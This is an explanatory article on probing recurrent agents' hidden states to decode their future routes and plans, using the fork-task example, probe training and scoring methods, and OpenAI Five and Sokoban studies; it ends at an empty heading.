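# Probing LSTM hidden states for latent intentions

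## What does an LSTM store, and what would it mean for an intention to be in it?

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time and carries an internal state from each step to the next. When an LSTM controls an agent, such as a simulated walker in a maze, it receives an observation at every step, updates its state and outputs an action. The state is a list of numbers that researchers can record. Probing means training a small separate classifier, the probe, to predict a chosen fact from those numbers. The fact is often something an onlooker could not see, such as which way the agent will turn at a fork it has not yet reached.

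Part of the interest in probing LSTMs for intentions comes from AI safety. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) point out that a network may come to pursue goals other than its training objective, and they think that knowing how networks represent plans and objectives could help people detect or correct this. A probe's score is easy to obtain but harder to interpret, in large part because of what an LSTM's state is made of.

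### The update, step by step

At the centre of the design, as Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, describe it, is a memory cell that can keep its value over time, surrounded by gates that regulate what flows in and out. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies another number: at 0 it blocks, at 1 it lets everything through. The network carries two vectors forward, the cell state $c$ and the hidden state $h$, and "recurrent state" means both together. Writing $x_t$ for the input at step $t$, the update is:

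$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) \quad \text{(forget gate)}$$

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) \quad \text{(input gate)}$$

$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) \quad \text{(output gate)}$$

$$\tilde{c}_t = \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c) \quad \text{(candidate)}$$

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$$

$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1, $\tanh$ squeezes it into −1 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Training sets the weights $W$, $U$ and $b$, which then stay fixed. Some versions add "peephole" connections that let the gates depend on $c$ directly, but the version above leaves them out. The first LSTMs had no forget gate. Researchers added it later so that the network could reset its own state, and when Greff and colleagues compared eight LSTM variants, they found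 that the forget gate was one of the two most critical components.

Suppose that an agent sees a sign pointing left at step 1 of a corridor, and only bare walls after that. One entry of $c$ starts at 0 (all numbers here are illustrative). At step 1 the sign drives the input gate to 0.95 and the candidate to 0.90, so the entry becomes 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. A sign pointing right would have made it −0.855. At step 2 the input gate is 0 and the forget gate is 0.99, so the entry becomes 0.99 × 0.855 = 0.846. The agent sees the same bare walls at step 2 whichever way the sign pointed, but the entry is still positive for left and negative for right.

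After ten such steps, the entry is 0.773. With a forget gate of 0.9 it would be 0.298, and with 0.5 it would be less than 0.001, so a lasting memory needs a forget gate very close to 1.

The output gate affects how strongly the sign appears in $h$. If the gate is 0.05 along the corridor and rises to 0.95 at the fork, the corresponding entry of $h$ stays at about 0.03 for the whole walk and jumps to 0.62 when the agent has to turn. The sign is strong in $c$ throughout, so an investigator who records only $h$ has a much weaker signal to probe until the agent reaches the fork.

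Real networks can be almost this tidy. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, examined an LSTM trained on text. Such a network has to remember whether a noun was singular or plural until it reaches the matching verb, and two units stored most of this information when the noun and verb were far apart. But an LSTM's equations don't require each fact to have its own entry. Training may just as well spread a fact over hundreds of entries, which is the main reason to use a trained classifier instead of reading the numbers by eye.

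### States that keep the layout of the grid

A plain LSTM holds its state as one flat list, in which no entry belongs to a particular place in the maze. *Convolutional LSTM Network* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ConvLSTM to forecast rain from radar maps. In a ConvLSTM, the inputs, the gates, $c$ and $h$ are grids with a short vector at each square. The network computes each square's next vector from the inputs and past states in that square's neighbourhood, using convolutions (one small set of weights slid across the whole grid) in place of matrix products.

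Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, built an agent out of these parts, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM or DRC. A DRC(D, N) agent stacks D ConvLSTM layers and runs the whole stack N times on the same observation before each move. If $g$ is one pass through the stack, $e_t$ the encoded observation and $s_t$ the collected $c$ and $h$ of every layer, then for N = 3 the update is

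$$s_t = g(g(g(s_{t-1}, e_t), e_t), e_t).$$

The top layer's output also feeds back into the bottom layer on the next pass. Each layer receives a pooled summary of the whole grid, so that information can cross the board faster than it would by moving square by square.

Guez and colleagues tested the agent on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a single wrong push can make the level unsolvable. DRC(3,3) solved 99 per cent of test levels after a billion training steps. A flat LSTM, stacked and repeated in the same way, solved 74 per cent.

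The DRC is attractive for probing because it is obvious where to look for information about a given square. In the agent studied in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), each layer's cell state is an 8 × 8 grid with 32 numbers per square, 2,048 in all, so a probe for one square can use just that square's 32 numbers. Bush and colleagues probe only $c$, while Taufeeque and colleagues probe $h$ and $c$ together.

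Sokoban also shows that a recurrent state can hold more than memories. The whole board is in view at every step, so the agent doesn't need to remember anything it can no longer see. Its state can instead carry unfinished computation from one move to the next, such as a half-planned route. Guez and colleagues mention that a purely feedforward network cannot do this, since it starts afresh at every step.

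### What counts as a latent intention

In probing, a latent intention at step $t$ is a variable that will affect behaviour after step $t$ but is not visible in the observation at step $t$. Unlike the ordinary meaning of intention, this definition does not require a mind, desire or awareness. To train a probe, an investigator must also be able to record the variable's value for each episode (one run of the task from start to finish).

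The variable may be the agent's own later choice, in which case the label comes from watching what happens. Bush and colleagues, for example, labelled each Sokoban square by whether the agent would step onto it again and, if so, from which side. They could fill in those labels only after the episode was over. There may be no fact about such a choice yet when the probe reads the state.

The experimenter assigns a private goal to the agent at the start ("go to the blue door") and hides it from everyone else. Because the network receives the goal as an input, its state may contain only a stored copy of the instruction.

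The goal may instead belong to another agent that the LSTM-controlled agent is watching. That goal also exists from step 1, but the observer's network never receives it as an input. The observer sees only the other agent's behavior, such as staying close to the left wall or slowing down near a door. At best, a probe on the observer's state can find an inference from that behavior, and the inference may be wrong even when the probe reads it perfectly.

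### The fork task

A small example shows how these cases differ. In the fork task, an agent walks down a corridor, reaches a fork at step 11 and goes left or right. The probe reads the recurrent state at an earlier step and has to predict which way the agent will go.

In version (a), a sign at step 1 points left or right and then disappears, and the agent has learned to follow it. Bakker tested an LSTM agent on this T-maze in *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (2001). The agent saw one of two codes at the start, a third all along the corridor and a fourth at the junction, so after the first step its view was the same whichever way the goal lay. With only three memory cells, the network learned the task in all ten runs for corridors of up to 50 steps.

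In *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of agent on single-turn T-mazes with corridors of up to ten steps. The LSTM agent succeeded in every episode in all four settings, while an agent without memory succeeded in at most half.

Version (b) has no sign. At steps 2, 3 and 4, the agent makes a small sidestep left or right and ends up back in the middle of the corridor, where the view is the same as before. The network gives left and right a probability of one half each, and the program that runs the agent picks one at random. At the fork, the agent takes the side to which it sidestepped more often. Its earlier sidesteps together determine the route, though no single one was a decision about the route.

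In version (c) there is no sign, and the agent walks straight ahead. At the fork, the network assigns left and right a probability of one half each, and the program picks one at random.

The table gives the highest accuracy, in per cent, that any probe could achieve in each version if it reads the state after the LSTM has processed the moves up to a given step. The figures are illustrative. They apply when the agent always follows the sign in (a) and the majority in (b), and when left and right are equally common.

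| Version | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 until the fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) removed sign | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| (b) earlier sidesteps | 50 | 75 | 75 | 100 |
| (c) coin flip at the fork | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The figure in version (b) is 75 after both the first and second sidesteps. After one sidestep, the other two will overturn it in a quarter of episodes. After two, half of the episodes are settled (100) and the other half are tied at one each (50), so the average is again 75.

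The ceilings follow from a plain property of recurrent networks. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, write the state as a function of the history, that is, of all observations so far and all past actions:

$$s_t = u(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t) = u^*(o_0, a_0, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t).$$

If an LSTM has fixed weights, a fixed starting state and no internal randomness, two episodes with the same history produce exactly the same hidden state. In version (c), an episode that will end on the left and one that will end on the right have identical histories up to the fork, so their states are identical too. Any probe of those states must give the same answer for both episodes and be wrong about one of them. The only accurate prediction is that the odds will be even. If a probe scored well above 50 per cent on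 a large set of fresh episodes of version (c), the likely explanation would be a fault in the experiment.

Only some agents receive their past actions as input. Lambrechts and colleagues feed the previous action back into the network. Guez and colleagues describe a policy that depends on the observations alone, so a past move can affect the state only by changing the view. Such an agent would have no record of its sidesteps in version (b), because the view afterwards is always the same, and so could not learn to follow their majority.

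Version (a) has the opposite problem. A probe can score close to 100 per cent, but the number it reads is the 0.773 left over from the sign. "The sign pointed left" and "the agent will go left" are true in exactly the same episodes, so the score can't show which of the two the probe has found. There is some reason to suspect it has found the sign. Lambrechts and colleagues trained recurrent networks, including LSTMs, on tasks that included T-mazes. They measured how much the hidden states had in common with the belief, meaning the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the possible states of the environment given the history. During training, the overlap grew for variables that mattered to acting well and shrank for irrelevant ones. In a T-maze, what matters is where the goal lies. An agent could hold that belief about the maze all the way down the corridor and work out the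 turn only at the last step. Adding a second sign halfway along, which reversed the meaning of the first in half of the episodes, would make the coming turn differ from the remembered sign in those episodes.

Even without a second sign, random action selection sometimes makes the agent's turn differ from the one the sign indicates. Bakker counted a run as successful if the agent turned correctly in more than 80 per cent of episodes under random selection, and he notes that this corresponded in practice to 100 per cent when the agent always took its top-rated action. If an agent turned correctly in exactly 80 per cent of episodes, a probe that read the sign without error would correctly predict only 80 per cent of its turns.

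### Decodable, explicit, used

"The intention is in the state" can mean at least three things, each needing different evidence. The weakest is that the variable is decodable, meaning that a probe predicts it better than a stated baseline on episodes held out from training. The baseline could be the same kind of probe given the current observation instead of the state. Version (a) easily passes this test.

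A stronger claim is that the network has made the variable explicit, meaning it has already computed the route and stores the result in a form that a simple readout can pick up without further computation. Version (b) shows how a variable can be decodable without being explicit. Suppose the state keeps the three sidesteps in three separate entries, +1 for left and −1 for right, and has no entry for the majority. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted entries and compare the total with a threshold, would still predict every turn correctly, because the sign of the sum gives the majority. The probe computes the majority itself, and the network may not compute it until it reaches the fork.

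The strongest claim is that the agent uses the variable, so that editing its representation mid-run changes the turn as predicted. Taufeeque and colleagues stress that a successful probe cannot establish this. They call a plan "causally represented" only if a simple model can predict the agent's future actions from the state and if changing the state then changes those actions to match. Bush and colleagues also probe first and intervene later.

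A successful edit is still weaker evidence of an early decision than it may seem. In version (b), overwriting two of the three stored sidesteps with "right" guarantees a right turn, even if the network doesn't encode the turn itself until the agent reaches the fork.

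## How is a probe for a hidden intention built, trained and scored?

The first step in building a probe for the fork task is to freeze the trained agent's weights. The labels depend on how the agent behaves, so a probe fitted to one version of the agent may not suit the next. Bush and colleagues collected new episodes and fitted new probes for every saved version of their Sokoban agent when they followed it through training.

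### From episodes to labelled rows

Suppose the investigator runs the frozen agent for 1,000 episodes. (All fork-task numbers in this section are illustrative.) The walls have a new random pattern in each episode, unrelated to the route, because otherwise many of the recorded states would be identical. At each of the ten steps before the fork, the program saves $h$ and $c$ with the episode and step numbers, which gives 10,000 rows.

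Each row holds the state after the LSTM has processed that step's move. A row saved after the agent has turned at the fork may therefore already contain the turn, and a probe can then score 100 per cent without predicting anything.

When an episode ends, the program labels all ten of its rows with the route the agent took, left or right, even if that route was a mistake. If the sign pointed left and the agent turned right, all ten rows get the label "right". *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (Askari, Teymourian and colleagues, 2026) follows the same rule for transformer networks that plan a tour through a set of points. The label there is the point that the frozen network will choose some steps later, whether or not it is the best one.

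Some episodes may end before the agent reaches the fork. If the investigator drops them, the results apply only to episodes in which the agent reached the fork. The investigator could keep them by adding a third label, "neither". Bush and colleagues' Sokoban labels include a class of this kind, NEVER, for squares the agent will not step onto again.

The investigator then puts 700 episodes in a training set and 300 in a test set. All ten rows of an episode go in the same set, because neighbouring steps resemble each other. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, also splits by episode, 70 to 30. Bush and colleagues drew 3,000 training episodes (about 106,600 steps) and 1,000 test episodes (about 25,700 steps) from separate sets of Sokoban levels.

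### Fitting the classifier

A linear probe multiplies the activations by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant and converts the result into a prediction. That is the general form given by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research. When the label is one of $K$ routes, the usual version is multinomial logistic regression. For a recorded state $s$, the probe assigns route $k$ the probability

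$$P(y = k \mid s) = \frac{\exp(w_k^\top s + b_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(w_j^\top s + b_j)}.$$

Each route has its own weight vector $w_k$ and constant $b_k$. Fitting means finding the values that minimise

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(y_i \mid s_i) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert w_k \rVert_2^2 .$$

The first term is small when the probe gives high probability to the routes the agent took in the $n$ training rows. The second term penalizes large weights, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

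A probe that reads only $h$ from a 256-unit LSTM and distinguishes two routes has 2 × 256 weights and 2 constants, or 514 parameters. Only the difference between the two routes' scores affects the prediction, so 257 parameters are enough to make the same predictions. Reading $h$ and $c$ together raises these counts to 1,026 and 513.

The penalty matters because a probe with 513 free parameters and no penalty can fit 513 training episodes perfectly at a given step, even if the labels are random (barring coincidences among the states). The training score is therefore nearly worthless, and the investigator should choose $\lambda$ on data kept out of both the final fit and the test set. Taufeeque and colleagues searched over penalty strengths this way. They used an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares and drives many weights to exactly zero.

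Bush and colleagues fitted each probe five times from different random starting weights. For the agent's future movements, the standard deviation of the F1 score (explained below) was under 0.001 for every class with their smallest probes. This is roughly as expected, since logistic regression with a squared penalty has a single best solution and every run should end up near it. The small spread shows that the fitting was stable, but not how much the score would change with other episodes or a second trained agent. Barez and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis across data splits as well as random seeds.

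Some researchers use probes with their own hidden layers, which can detect more complicated patterns but make it harder to tell how much of the result comes from the probe rather than the LSTM.

### Which numbers the probe should read

An investigator who isn't sure where the agent stores the route can fit one probe to $h$, one to $c$ and one to both. In the sign example, the memory was strong in $c$ all along the corridor and faint in $h$ until the fork, so the first two probes could give quite different results for the same agent. In the combined probe, the penalty can fall more heavily on $h$, because entries of $h$ always lie between −1 and 1, while entries of $c$ can grow larger and so need smaller weights to have the same effect. Rescaling every entry to the same spread, using only the training set, removes most of this difference.

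The investigator also has to decide whether to fit one probe per time step or a single probe for all of them. Ten separate probes can fit a representation that changes along the corridor, but each is trained on only 700 rows. A shared probe is trained on 7,000 rows, but these come from the same 700 routes, and it works well only if the network represents "left" in much the same way at every step. Askari and colleagues fit a separate probe for every network layer and every number of steps ahead. Bush and colleagues pool the time steps, as do Taufeeque and colleagues. Taufeeque's group leaves out the first five steps of each episode because the plan is still forming, so its average scores are weak evidence about the start of an episode.

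A global probe reads the whole state. A plain LSTM's state is flat, so there is no obvious alternative to a global probe. A DRC also allows a local probe, which reads only the numbers at one grid square and predicts something about that square. If a DRC agent saw the fork task as a map, a local probe could read the numbers at the first square of the left branch and predict whether the agent will step there.

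Local probes can be very small. Bush and colleagues' probe takes 32 numbers per square and has five classes (four directions and NEVER), so it has 160 weights. A probe that takes a 3 × 3 patch around the square needs 1,440 weights, and a global probe with five possible answers needs 10,240. The same 160 weights apply at all 64 squares of the board, so each time step supplies 64 labelled examples instead of one. Taufeeque and colleagues' local probes for the directions of movement take $h$ and $c$ from all three layers, which makes 192 numbers per square. Their global probes take 6,400 numbers from a single layer.

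Bush and colleagues found that giving their probes more inputs helped only a little. In the third layer, the 3 × 3 probe raised the average F1 score for the agent's movements from about 0.85 to 0.90, so most of the information a linear probe could use was already at the square itself. Their global probes for the agent's action one to ten steps ahead beat a probe of the raw observation by only a modest margin.

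The label changed along with the probe, so the weak result does not show that global probes are worse in general. Suppose that the state marks each square of the planned path with a direction. To find the action four steps from now, a probe would have to start at the agent's position and follow the path for four squares, which a linear probe can't do. The weak result suggests that the agent does not keep a simple time-ordered list of actions, but it does not show that the agent had no plan.

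### Route labels and propensity labels

An agent can either sample from its network's action probabilities or act greedily, which means always taking the top-rated action. Bush and colleagues' agent sampled during training and acted greedily afterwards. Moves in Sokoban have no randomness, so when the agent acts greedily, the board and the recurrent state together determine what happens next.

Greedy action selection would make versions (b) and (c) of the fork task useless for training a probe. The network gives left and right equal scores there, so a greedy program would break the tie the same way every time, and every episode would end on the same side. Sampling actions produces both routes but makes the route label noisy, because an agent that was 80 per cent likely to go left at step 5 can get the same "left" label as an agent that was certain to do so.

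A propensity label records the probability that the agent will go left. At step 5, the program saves the complete state of the environment and the agent's $h$ and $c$. It then restarts from there 100 times and counts how often the agent goes left. If 80 of the 100 continuations go left, the estimated propensity is 0.80, with a standard error of 0.04. Each continuation needs fresh random numbers, because otherwise all 100 will be identical and an undecided agent will look certain.

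To train on propensities, the investigator replaces the log-probability term for each row with

$$-\big[\hat{p}\,\log q + (1-\hat{p})\,\log(1-q)\big],$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the estimated propensity and $q$ is the probability that the probe gives to "left". This can be expensive: 100 continuations for each of 10,000 rows means a million runs. A cheaper plan is to train on ordinary route labels and estimate propensities only for the test episodes. With enough data, training on route labels leads to the same probabilities, because the average log loss is lowest when $q$ equals the true propensity.

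Labels can also combine an event with its timing. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) describes multi-layer probes that read the LSTM hidden state of OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. Training used short slices of long games, so the events of interest often came after a slice ended. Some probes therefore predicted a discounted sum of future milestones, in which an event $k$ steps away counts as $\gamma^k$ for some $\gamma$ below 1.

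In the fork task with $\gamma = 0.9$, a left turn would count as 0.35 from ten steps away and 0.90 from one step away, and a right turn would count as 0. The drawback is that the number mixes probability with distance, so a prediction of 0.45 could mean either a certain left turn seven or eight steps away or a 50% chance of one on the next step.

### The ceiling on accuracy

Propensities also show how well a probe could possibly do. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent will go left, given its recurrent state at step $t$. A probe that predicts "left" for this state will be right with probability $p$, and a probe that predicts "right" will be right with probability $1-p$. The best choice is the likelier side, so the highest achievable accuracy for this state is $\max(p, 1-p)$. Averaging over all the states that occur at step $t$ gives

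$$\text{ceiling} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(p,\, 1-p)\big].$$

If $p = 0.8$ in every episode, the ceiling on accuracy is 80 per cent. Predicting "left" at random 80 per cent of the time would give only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent. More data or a larger probe cannot raise the ceiling, because the remaining 20 per cent depends on random draws that haven't happened yet. With a test set of 300 episodes, the standard error is about 2.3 points, so a probe could score 82 per cent by luck, but 90 per cent would point to a mistake.

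The ceiling alone does not show whether there is anything for a probe to find. One agent may go left 80 per cent of the time regardless of what it has seen. Another may see a sign that points left in half of the episodes and right in the rest, and follow it 80 per cent of the time, so $p$ is 0.8 or 0.2. The ceiling is 80 per cent for both agents, but always guessing left scores 80 per cent on the first and only 50 per cent on the second.

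A ceiling estimated from few continuations tends to be too high. In version (c) the true ceiling is 50 per cent, but ten continuations from each state will rarely split exactly five to five. Taking the larger share for each state therefore gives an average of 62 per cent, and still gives 54 per cent with 100 continuations. The investigator can largely avoid this by using half of the continuations to pick the likelier side and the other half to measure how often the agent goes there.

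### Scores, and why 90 per cent can mean nothing

Suppose the agent goes left in 270 of the 300 test episodes. A probe that ignores the hidden state and always predicts "left" has an accuracy of 90 per cent. Any report of a probe's accuracy should also give this figure, called the majority-class rate.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the probe's accuracy on left-route episodes and its accuracy on right-route episodes. A probe that always predicts the same route scores 50 per cent. Macro F1 combines precision and recall. For each route, precision is the share of the probe's predictions of that route that are correct, and recall is the share of that route's episodes that the probe identifies. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and macro F1 is the average of the routes' F1 scores, with each route weighted equally.

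Recovery, which Allchin uses in a study of agents that steer a hidden automaton, measures how much of the distance between the majority-class rate and a perfect score the probe has covered:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{majority}}{1 - \text{majority}}.$$

The table compares three probes on the 300 episodes.

| Probe | Left correct (of 270) | Right correct (of 30) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro F1 | Recovery |
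|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts left | 270 | 0 | 90% | 50% | 0.47 | 0 |
| Catches most right turns | 246 | 24 | 90% | 86% | 0.78 | 0 |
| Same, with fewer false alarms | 261 | 24 | 95% | 88% | 0.87 | 0.5 |

The constant guess and the probe in the second row have the same accuracy and a recovery of 0, but the probe correctly identifies 24 of the 30 right turns, which it could hardly do without information about the route. Recovery corrects accuracy for the majority class but, like accuracy, does not distinguish the probe from the constant guess. Allchin reports balanced accuracy alongside recovery. A recovery of 1 also requires 100 per cent accuracy, which is not always attainable. For the agent that follows the sign 80 per cent of the time, even a perfect reading of the state gives a recovery of only (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

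The problem arises in practice in Sokoban, where the agent never returns to most squares. For comparison, Bush and colleagues trained a probe on the raw contents of a single square. It scored an F1 of 0.90 on NEVER, 0.23 on "right" and 0 on the other three directions. If the four directions are about equally common, those results imply an overall accuracy of about 81 per cent, even though the probe never predicted "up", "down" or "left". Its macro F1 is 0.23, against about 0.85 for the probe of the third layer's cell state.

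F1 scores need a baseline too. Taufeeque and colleagues' probe for whether their agent was walking in a circle had an F1 of 31.0 per cent, compared with 12.8 per cent for always answering "yes". The baseline score implies that the agent was circling in about 7 per cent of steps. Papers also differ in how they average F1. For probes with several classes, Taufeeque and colleagues treat each class as a separate yes-or-no question and compute one F1 from all the answers together. If every class is included, this equals accuracy, because each wrong prediction counts as one false positive and one false negative. Their F1 scores are therefore not directly comparable with Bush and colleagues' macro F1.

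Log loss is the first term of the training objective, computed on the test set. Lower is better. Unlike the other scores, it depends on the probe's confidence. If the agent goes left in 90 per cent of episodes, a probe that always gives "left" a probability of 0.90 has a log loss of 0.33, using natural logarithms. A probe that always gives it 0.99 has a log loss of 0.47, although both make the same predictions.

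Log loss can also reflect information that accuracy misses. In version (b), the second sidestep leaves the best possible accuracy at 75 per cent but lowers the best possible log loss from 0.56 to 0.35, because a good probe can now assign probabilities of 0 or 1 in the episodes that are already settled.

### Reading accuracy against steps before the fork

Researchers often plot a probe's accuracy against the number of steps left before the event. The table gives these accuracies for version (b), with a separate linear probe at each step. Left and right are equally common, so the majority-class rate is 50 per cent at every step.

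| Steps before the fork | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling (%) | 50 | 75 | 75 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Probe accuracy (%) | 50 | 73 | 74 | 88 | 90 | 99 |

The probe scores 73 per cent nine steps before the fork and 74 per cent eight steps before it. The highest possible score is 75 per cent and the standard error is about 2.5 points, so there is no sign that the probe is missing anything.

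Seven steps before the fork, all three sidesteps are over and the ceiling is 100 per cent, but the probe reaches only 88. Chance can't explain the 12-point gap. The state may no longer encode one of the sidesteps, or it may encode all three in a form that a linear probe trained on 700 episodes can't fully use.

The last point on the curve helps to decide between these explanations. Nothing the agent sees or does after the third sidestep gives any information about the route, so the LSTM can't recover a sidestep that has been lost from its state. If a probe reaches 99 per cent one step before the fork, nearly all of the information must already have been in the state six steps earlier. The late rise therefore comes from the information changing into a form that a linear probe can read more easily. This inference would be weaker with one probe shared across all steps, since the shared weights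 might suit the later steps better.

In the fork task, every episode contributes to every point on the curve. But Sokoban episodes vary in length, and Taufeeque and colleagues plot how well a probe predicts box movements up to 50 steps ahead. Only episodes in which a box moves at least 50 steps after the probe reads the state can contribute to the far end of the plot. These episodes may come from harder levels, or from levels where the agent wastes time, so the changing mix of episodes can explain part of the curve's shape.

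## Can a recurrent agent's own future route be decoded?

In Sokoban agents, a small linear probe on the recurrent state can decode much of the route the agent will take, in some cases dozens of moves ahead. Decoding what the agent will do at a given time, such as four moves from now, is harder. Results are less clear for other kinds of agent, including OpenAI Five, a Dota 2 system that was one of the first large recurrent agents studied this way.

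### Early decoders in OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five characters try to destroy each other's base, and an average game lasts about 40 minutes. OpenAI Five controlled each character on its team with an LSTM. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski reasoned in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* that the LSTM's memory was one of the few things that could keep a team's actions consistent over long periods, so it should contain information about plans. Their probes predicted milestones such as the team destroying one of the enemy's towers.

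Each training slice lasted only 34 seconds (256 steps), so it contained no label for a tower that fell a minute later. Saving whole games and labelling them afterwards would have avoided this, but Raiman and colleagues worried that probes trained on saved games would generalise poorly and miss how the agent reconsiders its plans.

Their solution was to define each label in terms of the next one:

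$$y_t = \max(\gamma\, y_{t+1},\; x_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is 1 when the milestone occurs and 0 otherwise, so the label still shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ for each step back. At the end of a slice, $y_{t+1}$ is unknown, so the training program uses the probe's current prediction instead. Reinforcement learning uses the same method to estimate long-term reward from short pieces of experience.

Because the rule takes a maximum, the label depends only on the nearest milestone and never exceeds 1. For rewards that accumulate, such as gold, the rule is a sum instead, $y_t = \gamma\, y_{t+1} + x_t$.

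In the fork task, suppose a slice ends at step 5, the agent turns left at step 11 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. (All fork-task numbers in this section are illustrative.) At step 6 the turn is five steps away, so a perfect probe would output $0.9^5 = 0.59$, and the label for step 5 would be 0.9 × 0.59 = 0.53. If the probe is still poorly trained and outputs 0.20 at step 6, the label for step 5 is only 0.18. The labels are therefore wrong at first and become more accurate as the probe improves.

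For the milestones in Dota 2, $\gamma$ was 1 − 1/900. If the label decays once per agent step, or about every 0.13 seconds, a milestone 30 seconds away has a label of 0.78 and one 90 seconds away has a label of 0.47.

Raiman and colleagues tested the probes on 1,000 games that the system played against itself. They turned the probes' outputs into yes-or-no predictions with a threshold chosen on 4,000 other games. The scores for the team's own objectives rose during training and peaked at about version 10,000 of the agent, out of 56,000. The researchers also recorded when the probes first predicted an objective correctly, which happened earlier for later versions of the agent.

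They concluded that OpenAI Five planned its objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead. They also applied the probes to two matches in April 2019 against OG, the world champions. In the first match, the probes predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was in position. In the second, the probes predicted an attack on a tower at the edge of the enemy base until an enemy character came to defend it.

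The earliest correct prediction is a generous measure, because it counts even if the probe changes its answer several times afterwards. The comparisons were also only between versions of the agent, with no probe trained on the game's observations. Such a baseline matters because when a team is already walking towards a tower, its position reveals much about its objective. The results show that the hidden state helps to predict objectives well in advance, but they are weaker evidence that it contains a plan, particularly as the probes could also predict the enemy's objectives.

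### A direction for every square

Bush and colleagues studied a simpler game and could use much simpler probes. They expected a Sokoban agent to plan in terms of individual squares. Their Agent Approach Direction label, described earlier, gives the side from which the agent will next step onto a square. A second label, Box Push Direction, gives the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or NEVER if it will not do so again. The labels change as the agent moves, so once it has stepped onto a square, that square's label refers to the next visit, if there is one. Across the board, the first label traces the agent's route and the second traces the routes of the boxes.

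The table gives the macro F1 for each label, calculated by averaging the per-class scores that Bush and colleagues report. Each probe reads either one square or the 3 × 3 patch around it.

| What the probe reads | Agent, one square | Agent, 3 × 3 | Box, one square | Box, 3 × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell state, layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Cell state, layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
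| Cell state, layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Raw observation | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

*Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, a blog post about the study, reports scores above 0.8 for the agent's route and 0.86 for the boxes, compared with 0.2 and 0.25 for probes that see only the raw observation of a single square. These are weak baselines, and a 3 × 3 view roughly doubles the score. Even so, the 32 numbers of cell state at one square predict the route far better than the raw contents of nine squares.

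Those 32 numbers can contain information from distant squares, because the network passes information across the board before each move. The probe's success means the network has gathered the information relevant to this square's future and stored it at that square.

Bush and colleagues also tried other labels. Probes scored slightly higher when they predicted only whether the agent would return to a square, and not from which side, so the state encodes the direction nearly as well as the visit itself. One-square probes scored somewhat lower when they predicted how the agent would leave a square instead of how it would enter. This fits the rules of the game, since an agent pushes a box by stepping onto the box's square.

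### More computation on an unchanged board

A high score could mean that the network recognises familiar layouts and recalls what usually works. To test whether the route develops through computation, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes. The network makes three passes per step, so it processed the same board 15 times. They applied the one-square probes after every pass, and the macro F1 rose over the 15 passes for both labels in all three layers.

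The observation did not change during this time, so the improvement must come from what the network did with the information it already had. The size of the improvement is harder to interpret, because the labels describe what the agent did after the waiting period. If the network first settles on one route and then switches to another, a probe that correctly decodes the first route is scored as wrong. The probes were also trained only on states from the end of each step, which may make them less reliable after earlier passes.

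Specially designed levels show a route changing more clearly. The agent starts next to a box, with a target just beyond it at the entrance to a corridor. Pushing the box onto that target looks attractive, but it blocks the corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. There were 80 such levels for each of several corridor lengths. To solve at least half of them, the agent needed no waiting when the corridor was 2 squares long, the shortest length, and three steps of waiting when it was 14 squares long.

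In the examples with 14-square corridors, the decoded route at first goes straight onto the nearby box. Over the following steps, the route grows backwards from the far end of the corridor. When it reaches the entrance, its first move changes and the agent pushes the box out of the way. Without the extra time, the agent makes the first move of the initial decoded route and fails. These examples are selected, but they are hard to explain if the probe is only picking up the general appearance of the board.

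The decoded routes also responded to mid-episode changes. When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned box route, the route bent around it in their examples. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the route sometimes switched to the shortcut and sometimes did not. The researchers suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop searching for better ones.

During the first 50 million training steps, the probe scores rose as the agent began to solve more levels when given time to wait, and the two were strongly correlated. This is modest evidence of a connection, since many things improve together early in training.

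### Box moves fifty steps ahead

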